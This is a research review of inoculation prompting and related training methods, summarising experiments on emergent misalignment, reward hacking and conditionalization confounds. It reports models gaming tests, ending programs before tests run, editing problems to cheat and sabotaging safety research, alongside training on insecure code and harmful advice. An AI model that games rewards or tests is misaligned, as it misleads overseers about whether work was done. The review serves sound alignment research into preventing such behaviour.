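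In the main experiments, a version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same problems with and without these openings. The comparison model was first fine-tuned on the correct solutions and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When tested without openings, the model trained with them solved over three times as many of the training problems as the comparison model, a lead of more than 45 percentage points. It also reached the comparison model's accuracy with half the compute, even counting the compute used to find the solutions. On the 2025 AIME problems, its accuracy was 12% higher.

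These gains don't measure transfer alone, because the model also practised on problems without openings. In other experiments, Setlur and colleagues gave the model openings on every training problem, and its performance without openings still improved substantially. They call this *back-generalization*, because training on the later part of a solution improves the model's ability to start one.

Their explanation is that the same weights produce the beginning and the end of a solution, so a method learned halfway through a problem can also become more likely at the beginning. This could not happen if the model stored its behaviour for every situation separately. The model doesn't seem to be just copying the openings. When an opening contained a poor strategy, training with it still led the model to reject that strategy, and took less compute than ordinary reinforcement learning.

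Setlur and colleagues also prove that if a single model could produce all the correct solutions, then any model that does best on a mixture of the original problems and problems with openings also does best on the original problems alone. The proof requires the original problems to be in the mixture. If every problem came with an opening, a model could get a perfect score by finishing solutions that it can't start on its own.

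*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well success with a hint will carry over. It measures *hint reliance*, which is how much more likely the hint makes a correct solution. If reliance is the difference in log-probability with and without the hint h, it is the same quantity that the small-loss principle subtracts for a prefix. A short calculation gives a lower bound on success without the hint:

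P(correct | x) ≥ P(correct | x, h) × e^(−r)

Here r is the average reliance, in nats, over the correct solutions that the model writes with the hint. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and r is 0.5, it must succeed at least 30% of the time without one. If r is 5, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.3%. A hint that reveals a crucial step tends to have high reliance, because the model would rarely have written that solution without the hint. The method therefore trains a second model to write hints that lead to some correct answers but keep reliance low.

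## Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

A hint in the prompt helps a model learn something its developer wants. In *inoculation prompting*, the prompt instead asks for an undesired trait that appears in the training data. The aim is that, without the request, the model will show only the desired trait it learned from the same data.

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues mostly trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Wichers and colleagues mostly trained small open models. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

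### The argument for inoculation

Suppose a developer has thousands of programming examples in tidy Python, but every solution just returns the value that the visible test checks. The developer adds a request to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The argument that the model will learn the Python without the cheating has four premises:

1. The request already makes the undesired trait likely.
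2. The request doesn't make the desired trait likelier.
3. Training therefore changes the weights mainly toward the desired trait.
4. Those changes also act when the request is absent.

The small-loss principle explains why training would concentrate on whatever the request leaves unexplained, but it doesn't guarantee that what the model learns will appear without the request. So inoculation can fail in two ways. The undesired trait can appear in unprefixed use, which is called *leakage*, or the desired trait can disappear when the request is removed. An experiment that measures only the drop in the undesired trait can't detect the second failure.

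### Skills that remained without the request

Tan and colleagues tested this directly with their toy dataset of maths answers in capitalised Spanish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it with a request for either Spanish or capitals, then gave the model neutral system prompts. The table shows how often its answers had only one of the two traits.

| Request in training | System prompt in the test | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
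|---|---|---|---|
| Speak Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
| Speak Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Write in capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
| Write in capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

When the request was for capitals, Spanish carried over almost perfectly. Capitals carried over much less reliably when the request was for Spanish, and the result depended heavily on which neutral prompt the researchers used. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish also made the model worse at learning capitals, for reasons Tan and colleagues call unclear. They write that this did not happen in Qwen, but that conclusion seems to rest on the test with "Be concise."

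They also trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, with a request for Spanish in front of the Spanish ones only. The model then answered in French and never in Spanish. This is a weaker test of transfer, because the model could learn to answer in French from the examples that had no request.

Another experiment concerned *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. For example, GPT-4.1 becomes hostile to humans in some unrelated conversations after training on code with hidden security flaws. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant." in front of the insecure code during training. When tested without that prompt, the model rarely gave misaligned answers, but it still wrote highly insecure code on 100 held-out tasks like those in training. It did so less on two other sets of programming problems.

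Writing insecure code is unwanted in practice, but it serves as the desired trait here because the prompt targeted only the broader malice. The result is good evidence that a narrow behaviour can persist after the prompt is removed. On two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, the models also scored about the same as models trained without the prompt.

Wichers and colleagues tested useful skills, in four settings.

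| Training data | Undesired trait | Desired skill without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Python solutions written to pass one visible test | Gaming the test | More correct solutions than after ordinary training |
| Restaurant reviews where any mention of ambiance comes with a high score | Scoring by the mention of ambiance | Best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths problems where the user's proposed answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Small drop on the same kind of problem, gain on a related kind |
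| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Abuse | Slightly more persuasive |

In the programming setting, a solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Training with two of the four requests produced models that did better than the untrained one, even though every training example was a cheating solution. The models can't have learned correct solutions from those examples, and Wichers and colleagues think they learned to follow instructions and write proper Python syntax. When half of the examples were correct, all four requests led to models that did better than the untrained one.

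The other settings give less information about skill. For the reviews, one accuracy score measures both the skill and the bad habit, because the researchers reversed the link between ambiance and sentiment in the test. The gain in persuasiveness may appear because the language model that judged the replies rates politer ones higher.

Real data often contain few bad examples, so it also matters whether the request does harm when there are none. Wichers and colleagues repeated all four experiments on clean data and found no significant loss of the main skill. But the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

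Africa and Holmes retested three of these settings on models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, using a version of the method that mixes in clean examples. The share of answers that gamed the tests fell from 87–99% to about 5%, and the models wrote correct code 60–67% of the time. The clean examples may account for some of that coding skill. In the maths setting, agreement with wrong answers fell from 30% to 18% in one model and stayed at 15% in another. On Reddit replies, the harassment score fell by a few points in two models but more than doubled in the third. The method seems to work much better on test-gaming than on the other two traits.

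### Prompts that elicit the behaviour

If inoculation works because the request already produces the unwanted behaviour, then requests that produce more of it should protect better. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the behaviour before training, and how well it suppressed the behaviour when used in training. The correlations between the two were 0.57 for programming with the model Mixtral, 0.57 for maths, 0.69 for Reddit replies and 0.90 for reviews.

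A developer can therefore screen prompts without any training runs. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between prompts. The researchers included neutral and irrelevant prompts, so part of the correlation comes from the difference between relevant and irrelevant wording. The correlation may be weaker among prompts that all ask for the behaviour.

The screening works best for discarding bad candidates. In the maths setting, every prompt that failed to bring out agreement before training also failed in training, but three prompts that brought out a lot of agreement didn't work well. Small changes in wording also mattered. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct." was effective, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less so.

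Some prompts also worked without eliciting the behaviour they requested. Qwen2-7B, which had no instruction training, never gamed the tests when asked to, yet the same requests protected it during training. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts that requested harmful advice often failed to produce it in the untrained model, perhaps because the model refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings and settled on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." A prompt that the model refuses may still affect the loss, because it can make a harmful answer much more likely even if the model still almost never writes it.

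Tan and colleagues tested the premise more directly by changing which behaviour the model associated with a prompt. They first trained Qwen to speak German when told "You are Alice." and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice." in front. Afterwards, the model still spoke Spanish when told it was Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made it speak German as Bob too. The prompt's wording was identical in both cases, so the association learned in the first stage must have kept the German from spreading.

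The effect was less consistent in a version with capitals and Spanish, where a name the model had learned to associate with capitals gave much less protection than an explicit request for capitals.

### A simple model of what training adds

Appendix H of Wichers and colleagues' paper turns the argument into an equation. It uses the share of the gain carried over, here called k, and assumes that training with the request brings a trait exactly to its level in the data, T*. If B₀ and B₁ are again the untrained model's levels without and with the request, the level without the request after training is

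A₀ = B₀ + k (T* − B₁)

Both traits follow this equation. Here are made-up numbers for k = 0.9 and a level of 80 in the data.

| Trait | Before, no request | Before, with request | After, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired | 10 | 75 | 14.5 |
| Desired, unaffected by the request | 20 | 20 | 74 |
| Desired, but the request raises it too | 20 | 60 | 38 |

The undesired trait stays low, even if it transfers well, because the request leaves only five points for training to add. If k were 0, neither trait would carry over, and the experiment would look like a complete success to anyone who measured only the undesired trait.

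The equation also shows that keeping the whole skill is demanding. When k is 1, the request only has to avoid raising the desired trait. When k is 0.9, the request would have to lower the desired trait from 20 to about 13 before training, and when k is 0.5, the required level is below zero. So any real weakness in transfer means losing some of the desired skill, however well the developer words the request.

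Wichers and colleagues tested the model by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits. When the answers were playful and brief, and the training prompt asked for brevity, GPT-4.1 mini kept almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, and the prompt asked for playfulness, it also failed to learn the empathy. Playful answers tend to be warm, so asking for playfulness had already raised both traits, as in the last row of the table.

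The maths setting has the opposite problem because the request covers too little. Training with prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced its praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers, even though praise and agreement always occurred together in the training data.

Across 32 combinations of data, request and trait, k was close to 1, though somewhat lower where training had a large effect. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The training prompt ended with a line such as "Write a brief response.", and the neutral prompt left out only the adjective. Removing one word probably disturbs a skill less than removing a whole system prompt.

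### Where the weight changes act

To see what the weights were learning, Tan and colleagues tracked the probability of one-word answers under a neutral prompt while they trained Qwen with the request for Spanish. As expected from the argument, English answers in capitals became highly probable, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon levelled off.

Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between the change each gradient update made to the model's internal activations and a direction associated with "evil" answers. When the model was trained on evil answers, the cosine was 0.0122 with no prompt, 0.0145 with neutral prompts and only 0.0023 with prompts that requested evil. Requesting evil therefore reduced the movement in that direction by about four fifths.

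But that push can't be the whole explanation. When they deleted this part of the gradient and used no prompt, the model became about as evil, scoring 89.6 out of 100 instead of 90.0. Deleting it during inoculated training left the protection intact. The request must also reduce how much the model learns the trait in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

Their results on capitals give the clearest reason to doubt the last premise. They rewrote the evil answers in capitals, though the requests never mentioned capitals. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the text in the model's answers was in capitals. With a request drawn at random from three versions, the share fell to 54.8%. They had chosen three versions because it was the smallest number that preserved at least half of the capitals, so the 54.8% partly reflects that choice. With a single fixed request, the protection against evil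 was nearly complete, but the harmless habit of writing in capitals also largely failed to carry over.

### Reinforcement learning

In supervised training, the request changes how the model learns from fixed examples. In reinforcement learning it also changes the examples, because the model writes its own answers with the request in its prompt. Developers using reinforcement learning worry about *reward hacking*, earning the reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. They may want to prevent the hacking itself, or only the broader misalignment that can come with it.

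*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's training environments for coding. Models that learned to hack these environments also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but misalignment was 75–90% lower. That figure doesn't measure how much coding skill the models had without the prompt.

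*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and five runs per condition. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned. Models whose prompts called hacking aligned behaviour also learned to hack, but were about as well behaved as models that never learned to. This experiment can't show whether coding skill transfers either, because the reward favoured code that passed incorrect tests. Another open replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

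In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did measure the skill, in a small experiment that trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The model could write a correct expression, or cheat by editing the problem or its test. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions of which 1.2% cheated, and ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate above 96%. When the model was instructed to exploit the loophole during training, it almost never cheated after the instruction was removed. But its rate of correct solutions dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better, and the rate of correct solutions reached about 78%.

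This loss of skill has a plausible cause that doesn't exist in supervised training. If a request makes the model cheat on every attempt, the model gets full reward without practising the task. It then stops learning from the problem, just as it does when every attempt fails. So the model might have learned little skill, even if everything it learned carried over.

### General and specific prompts

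Anthropic's prompts for reinforcement learning were fairly general, while Wichers and colleagues got their best supervised results with prompts that described the exact misbehaviour. The difference matters because developers often don't know in advance how a model will cheat. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), Jose argues that inoculation becomes much less useful if complex traits need detailed prompts.

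One proposed explanation depends on who writes the training answers. In supervised training, the answers come from elsewhere and may contain bad behaviour that the request doesn't cover. For example, if the request is to game the tests but an answer insults the user, the model can still learn to insult people. In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself. If a normally honest model cheats with the request in its prompt, the request probably caused the cheating. Rewarding the answer can then strengthen the link between the request and the cheating, and this link has no effect when the request is absent.

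A short calculation supports part of this. The small-loss principle subtracts how much likelier the request c makes an answer y:

s = log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x)

If the model samples its answers with the request, the average of s is KL( p(· | c, x) ‖ p(· | x) ), which is never negative. If it samples them without the request, the average is −KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | c, x) ), which is never positive. So unless the two distributions are identical, adding the request raises the average log-probability of answers sampled with it and lowers that of answers sampled without it. These are averages over all answers, so an individual cheating answer sampled without the request could still be much more likely with it.

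The same reasoning raises a problem for *recontextualization*, a related method that Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This produces more honest attempts, which should help the model learn the task. But when the model cheats anyway, the permissive prompt didn't cause the cheating and may not explain it, so training on those answers could make cheating more likely in general.

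In reply, researchers who work on recontextualization point out that, under the same training prompt, identical answers give the same update whichever prompt produced them, so any difference must come from the text of the answers. Supporters of the on-policy explanation accept this but expect the text to differ, because a model with permission to cheat may cheat in a different way from one without it.

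A model that cheats against instructions may also write out reasoning such as "I'm not supposed to do this, but I will". Training on that reasoning could spread defiance even if the prompt explains the cheating. Still, recontextualization has reduced misbehaviour in the experiments so far. A compromise would be to generate answers under the discouraging prompt and discard any that are improbable under the permissive one. The on-policy explanation is still a hypothesis that no one has tested directly.

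The contrast between general and specific prompts is also less sharp than it seems. Tan and colleagues' short prompt about a malicious, evil assistant worked in supervised training on three different datasets, but the broad malice it was meant to suppress was itself a general trait. A prompt for supervised training probably needs to cover the whole undesired trait, and a short description can do that if the trait is easy to name.

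### Whether the prompt changes what the act means

Researchers disagree about why it helps to tell a model that hacking is acceptable. One explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding a model for cheating makes the other conduct more likely too. If the model has permission, according to this explanation, cheating is no longer a sign of bad character. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore recommend telling models accurately how they are trained, including that some environments reward exploits.

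The other view is that the request makes the unwanted act likely, so gradient descent strengthens the link between the request and the act and leaves general behaviour mostly unchanged. On this view, the model's understanding of its situation doesn't matter.

Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model expressed this belief when asked directly and defended it in debates. They then trained it to hack, without an inoculation prompt. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

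If the outcome depended on the meaning of the act, the documents should have helped. Jose and Stastny suggest that the belief was too shallow to override the association from pretraining. Similar documents did work when they created a new association between hacking and judging actions by their consequences. The result also fits the second view, because a belief stored in the weights is present both in training and in use, whereas a prompt can account for the behaviour during training and then be removed.

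One result from Tan and colleagues is hard to explain by the meaning of the training prompt alone. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to love owls, which raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owls" seems to have mattered more than the attitude the prompt expressed towards them.

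The other result concerns insecure code that a user requests for a class on computer security. Training on it doesn't produce emergent misalignment, but when Tan and colleagues gave the trained model the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", it gave some misaligned answers, while the original model gave none. The result is therefore weaker support for the view that meaning matters than it first appears, because if the classroom had made the code innocent, mentioning it again should have been harmless.

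The content of a prompt clearly matters, as the experiment with Alice and Bob shows, but mainly because it makes the trained behaviour likely. There is much less evidence that the model's moral view of the act matters. Reinforcement learning could be different, since a model that reasons before it acts can consider its situation, and the experiment with synthetic documents used only one model and one environment.

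### Combining inoculation with alignment pretraining

Developers can also try to prevent misalignment much earlier, during pretraining. In *alignment pretraining*, they select data with more examples of AI systems behaving well and fewer of them behaving badly. *Inoculation prompting open questions and my research* summarises a 2026 finding by Tice and colleagues that this improves alignment in general but doesn't prevent emergent misalignment.

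*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation prompting on three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, two with alignment pretraining and one without. After training on harmful examples, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3% of the time. Strong inoculation prompts reduced this to 0.2–0.3%. So the methods don't seem to interfere with each other, although alignment pretraining added little or nothing to the protection against this problem. The evidence is less precise for weaker prompts, because the researchers counted effects as equivalent if they were within three percentage points of each other, which is almost half the original rate of misaligned answers.

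Prompts that asked for the bad behaviour also worked better than placebo prompts. Part of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If the models had learned to misbehave only when they saw the prompt, including it should have removed the protection.

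## When a fixed prefix holds back every trait

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep the undesired trait out of ordinary use while preserving the desired one. But a fixed prompt can hold back both traits if the model learns to show them only when that prompt is present. The prompt's meaning would then hardly matter, and an unrelated sentence, such as one about honey, might suppress misbehaviour in ordinary use as effectively as a prompt that requests the misbehaviour.

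### Conditionalization and inoculation

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* defines the effect by comparing one trained model's behaviour under different prompts. A trait is *conditionalized* to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows it substantially more with the pattern than with a diverse set of prompts that lack it. If E(c) is how strongly the model shows the trait under a prompt c that contains the pattern, then the trait is conditionalized when

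E(c) ≫ average of E(d), over varied prompts d without the pattern

The prompts d have to vary because any single one might resemble the training prompt. A prompt that asks for Spanish makes almost any chat model write more Spanish, trained or not, so for that trait it makes sense to subtract the difference that the untrained model already shows.

Riché and Warncke contrast idealised versions of the two effects. Inoculation mainly affects the undesired trait and requires a prompt relevant to that trait. Conditionalization affects all traits, and any fixed pattern in the training data can cause it, whatever the pattern means. Scrambled web addresses worked as labels in pretraining for a similar reason. They think inoculation prompting involves both effects in practice. The model quickly learns to link the undesired trait to the request, so it doesn't need to learn a general version of that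 trait, but it may also link the desired trait to the request.

The equation from the previous section, A₀ = B₀ + k (T* − B₁), helps to separate inoculation from conditionalization. Inoculation works by raising B₁ for the undesired trait, while conditionalization lowers k, the share of the gain that carries over, for every trait. An irrelevant prompt leaves B₁ equal to B₀, so any shortfall after training must come from a lower k.

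In a made-up example, the undesired trait starts at 10 and the desired trait at 20. Both are at 80 in the data, and the request raises only the undesired trait, to 75.

| Training prompt | k | Undesired trait after training | Desired trait after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Fixed irrelevant sentence | 0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| Fixed request | 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Request in many wordings | 1 | 15 | 80 |

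The fixed request lowers the undesired trait by 67.5 points compared with the first row. But the irrelevant sentence lowers it by 35 points, so about half of that drop does not depend on what the request means.

### "Real" and "fake" inoculation

In early 2026, a commenter on the forum LessWrong drew a similar contrast, between "real" and "fake" inoculation. The commenter was replying to Mallen's post about general and specific prompts in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, but said the reply was on a different point.

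According to the comment, real inoculation depends on the meaning of the prompt. A random string would not work, and neither would a prompt that told the model not to misbehave. Capabilities learned with the prompt can carry over to use without it. In fake inoculation, the prompt is just a trigger, and a random string would work equally well. The capabilities and the bad behaviour should then both appear only when the trigger is present.

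The commenter cites a result by the researcher Alex Cloud, who trained a model to behave badly only when an inoculation prompt was present. The model was not generally misaligned without the prompt, but with it, the model was more misaligned than one trained on the same bad data with no prompt. Using a random string as the prompt had about the same effect. The commenter's explanation is that the model had split in two, and the half that the prompt activated had trained only on bad data.

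Another participant agreed about random strings but objected that a trigger can't explain the insecure code experiment. Tan and colleagues found that, without the prompt, the model in that experiment still wrote insecure code but lost most of the broad misalignment. The participant guessed that each mechanism accounts for about half of the effect there.

The objection is reasonable but not decisive. The programming tasks in the test looked like those in training, so the model could have recognised the training context from the task, even without the system prompt. General questions about gender roles or making money have no such cue.

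Tan and colleagues have better evidence that the prompt's meaning mattered in their experiment. They also trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with two other prefixes. One was a meaningless string, and the other was a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working prompt but said only that users often ask for code. Neither prevented emergent misalignment. The prompts that worked either requested malice or described subtle errors in the code.

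### Seven experiments with irrelevant and reworded prompts

Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from the two papers that introduced inoculation prompting. They used weaker models than the original researchers and ran each training condition once. They wanted to answer four questions:

- Do irrelevant prompts also suppress traits?
- Does rewording the request during training weaken its effect on the undesired trait?
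- Does the request also suppress traits that it doesn't target?
- Does simply removing or replacing a neutral prompt suppress traits?

A "yes" to any of these questions would suggest that conditionalization explains part of the published results. The irrelevant prompts included "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." and "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York." Before training, the researchers checked that such prompts did not bring out the traits. They used several thousand versions of the reworded requests or, with small datasets, repeated each version at most once.

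#### Pairs of styles

The first experiment used data similar to the data Wichers and colleagues had used to test their equation. A model answered about 10,000 instructions while prompted to show two traits, such as writing in French and being playful. Riché and Warncke then trained a model on these answers with a prompt that requested only the undesired trait, such as "Give a playful response to the following message:".

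With a single fixed request, the desired trait almost disappeared when the model had no prefix at test time. This happened for both pairs tested, French with capitals and poetic with sceptical answers. With many rewordings of the request, the desired trait came back and the undesired one stayed suppressed.

They tested French and playful answers with a neutral prefix, "Give a response to the following message:". Some irrelevant prompts suppressed a trait partly or completely, and the fixed request suppressed both traits. Rewording the request restored most of the French but only slightly increased the playfulness. When they tested without the neutral prefix, the irrelevant prompts and the fixed request suppressed both traits completely.

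This supports the earlier suspicion that Wichers and colleagues found k close to 1 because their test prompt was almost the same as the training prompt.

#### Spanish and capitals

The second experiment is the clearest case in which a fixed pattern did not hold back the traits. Riché and Warncke trained a model on maths answers in capitalised Spanish and tested it on ordinary chat requests with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Irrelevant prompts in training made both traits carry over better, which the researchers found surprising. On held-out maths problems, both traits were near their maximum whether or not training had included the irrelevant prompts.

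Yet a fixed request for one trait suppressed both. So a constant sentence in front of the training data can't by itself explain the loss of the desired trait. Perhaps a sentence about how to answer is a stronger cue than a fact about Venus, because the model has already learned to change its style in response to instructions. Rewording the request brought back the desired trait, but it also increased the undesired one.

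In the first experiment, irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the training set grew, presumably because the model had more opportunity to learn the link between the prompts and the traits. In the second, which used Spanish and capitals, there was no clear trend with the amount of data.

#### Emergent misalignment

Three of the experiments trained models on narrow bad behaviour: harmful medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking. The narrow behaviour counts as the desired trait and broad misalignment as the undesired one.

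In each of the first two experiments, one irrelevant prompt noticeably reduced misalignment. For medical advice, a prompt about being a chess player did this while leaving the narrow behaviour intact. The fixed requests generally suppressed both traits, although for insecure code the prompt that asked for general misalignment didn't work at all. Rewording the requests removed most or all of their protection against misalignment.

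Even a change between two prompts unrelated to misbehaviour had an effect. Models trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant." were clearly less misaligned than models both trained and tested with that second prompt. An inoculated model always faces a change of prompt at test time, but the ordinary model it is compared with often does not, so part of the difference between them can come from the change alone.

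Irrelevant prompts reduced misalignment more than they reduced the narrow behaviour, which is odd because conditionalization is supposed to affect every trait. A reply under the post suggests that the test for the narrow behaviour is too close to the training data. Conditionalization may first weaken side effects that appear far from the training examples, and only later what the examples directly teach. For medical advice, the researchers measured the narrow behaviour on the training questions themselves.

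*Inoculation Adapters* raises a related objection to testing methods on a narrow trait paired with its own generalisation. Any method that limits all generalisation will look successful on this test, because it keeps the narrow trait and loses the broad one. Developers usually want the useful trait to generalise too. A fairer test needs two traits that both spread beyond the training tasks, such as speaking French and misalignment.

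Riché and Warncke tried something like this by adding citations to the harmful medical advice and treating them as the desired trait. Here the fixed request increased the use of citations while suppressing misalignment. They got a similar result with abusive Reddit replies. But they point out that misaligned or abusive answers may leave less room for citations, so removing the bad trait could by itself increase the desired one.

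#### The two experiments that did not replicate cleanly

The programming experiment, which used solutions written to pass one visible test, produced no statistically significant emergent misalignment. The original researchers' prompts had also been much better at getting correct code from the model. One request did suppress the desired skill, but it described the training solutions so fully that the model may have had nothing left to learn.

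The persuasive but abusive Reddit replies were the other problem case. Riché and Warncke's untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original experiment. The training replies scored only 0.17–0.18, so training made their model less persuasive, whereas it had made the original model more persuasive. They attribute the difference to small changes in prompting. If they are right, some of the original gain in persuasiveness came from a poorly prompted starting model. Training with no prefix produced the most abuse. Irrelevant prompts, fixed requests and reworded requests all reduced it, and fixed requests worked best on average.

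The table gives the researchers' own ratings of how strongly each experiment supports a "yes". In the last column, they rate whether the undesired trait was close to its maximum when the training and test prompts were the same.

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Rewording restores the desired trait | Fixed request suppresses both traits | Undesired trait peaks with matching prompts |
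|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles | Strong | Strong | Strong | Only in tests with no prefix |
| Spanish and capitals | No, opposite effect in chat | Strong | Strong | Mostly no |
| Medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Medical advice with citations | Strong | No, only part of the undesired trait returns | No | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
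| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Programming tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Reddit replies | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate | Weak |
| Reddit replies with citations | Moderate | No, only part of the undesired trait returns | No | Moderate |

### Why rewording is not free

In the made-up example, rewording the request raised the desired trait from 50 to 80 and the undesired one only from 12.5 to 15. Riché and Warncke found a similar pattern with pairs of styles. In most of the other experiments, the undesired trait came back much more strongly.

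The simple equation can't explain this if the new wordings bring out the undesired trait as well as the original did. They may not, since small changes in wording can make a request much less effective. Or inoculation may depend partly on a link that the model forms between the prefix and the trait during training. When the same sentence appears thousands of times, the model can link the trait to it quickly, before a general version of the trait develops. With thousands of different sentences, the link forms more slowly and the model learns more of the trait in general.

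Riché and Warncke favour the second explanation but call it speculative. If it is right, keeping the prompt fixed contributes both to the protection and to the loss of skill. Grant and colleagues' results on "evil" answers in capitals fit this explanation, because a single fixed request protected best but also held back most of the capitals.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that if every example in the data starts with the request, none shows the desired behaviour without it.

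### Patterns that remain after rewording

Rewording the prefix removes the fixed sentence but leaves other patterns. Chat models mark the beginning and end of a system prompt with special tokens (*delimiters*). If every training example has a system prompt, every example also has these tokens, however much the text between them varies. Riché and Warncke report that when they train with varied system prompts and test with none, the delimiters alone can still tie a trait to the training context.

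"No system prompt" is ambiguous, because the software for some Qwen models inserts a default prompt if the user leaves it out. A similar problem arose in pretraining with web addresses, where several tests kept an empty label in front of the prompt.

A shared meaning can also serve as the pattern, even when the wording varies. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for a class, with varied wording and reasons for the request. These models almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so 7.1% of the time when the questions were put in a prompt about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either prompt, so the educational wording did not cause misalignment by itself. A model may therefore still learn "someone is asking for this" as a condition,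 even if the request is reworded thousands of times.

### When the prompt describes the whole answer

A prompt can also keep a trait out because the model learns almost nothing in training. Riché and Warncke call this the optimal policy confound. An inoculation prompt should describe only the undesired part of the answer. If it describes everything the model would learn from the data, the loss can hardly fall, and the model develops neither the desired trait nor the undesired one.

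The programming request that suppressed the desired skill probably did this. The requests for harmful medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking in the three misalignment experiments may have done it too, because they name the narrow behaviour the model is supposed to learn. In the insecure code experiment, no other request worked, so that experiment gives little support for selective inoculation.

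*Inoculation Adapters* makes the same point with an extreme example. Setting the learning rate to zero would completely prevent emergent misalignment, but it would also stop the model from learning anything the developer wants it to learn.

The confound could also affect more realistic tests. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, Jose reports that the only prompt that eventually worked drew heavily on the prompt used to generate the dataset. Such a prompt nearly describes the whole target output. It may have separated the traits well, or it may have reduced learning of every trait, and measuring misalignment alone can't distinguish the two.

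Testing both the trained and untrained models with the training prompt would help show whether the skill is conditionalized on the prompt or the prompt left nothing to learn. If the skill is conditionalized, the trained model should do better than the untrained one (A₁ − B₁ is large). If the prompt left nothing to learn, they should do about equally well (A₁ − B₁ is close to zero).

### How much of the effect is indiscriminate

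Riché and Warncke conclude that indiscriminate conditionalization explains part of the measured effect of inoculation prompting in at least some experiments. They can't say how much, because the amount depends strongly on the setup. In a few cases an irrelevant prompt worked as well as the inoculation prompt, but it usually had a much smaller effect. They do not think the earlier results point in the wrong direction, and they believe most of the effect is genuine when inoculation prompting works well.

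This seems a fair reading of their evidence. Each condition was run only once, so the size of any one effect is uncertain, but a fixed request suppressed the desired trait in too many setups for chance to be a good explanation. The evidence about irrelevant prompts is less consistent. They had the opposite effect for Spanish and capitals, and similar controls had no effect in Tan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1.

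In a later experiment, from August 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful medical advice with four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine, and how closely, on a scale from 0 to 1, its medical answers matched the bad advice in the data.

| Training prompt | Misaligned answers, no prompt | Bad medical advice, no prompt | Bad medical advice, training prompt |
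|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 0.77 | – |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| One of three neutral facts | 14.3% | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 rewordings of the evil prompt | 16.7% | 0.29 | 0.76 |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 3.7% of the time, so the fixed evil prompt removed essentially all of the increase. Neutral facts, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland, produced about two thirds of that reduction.

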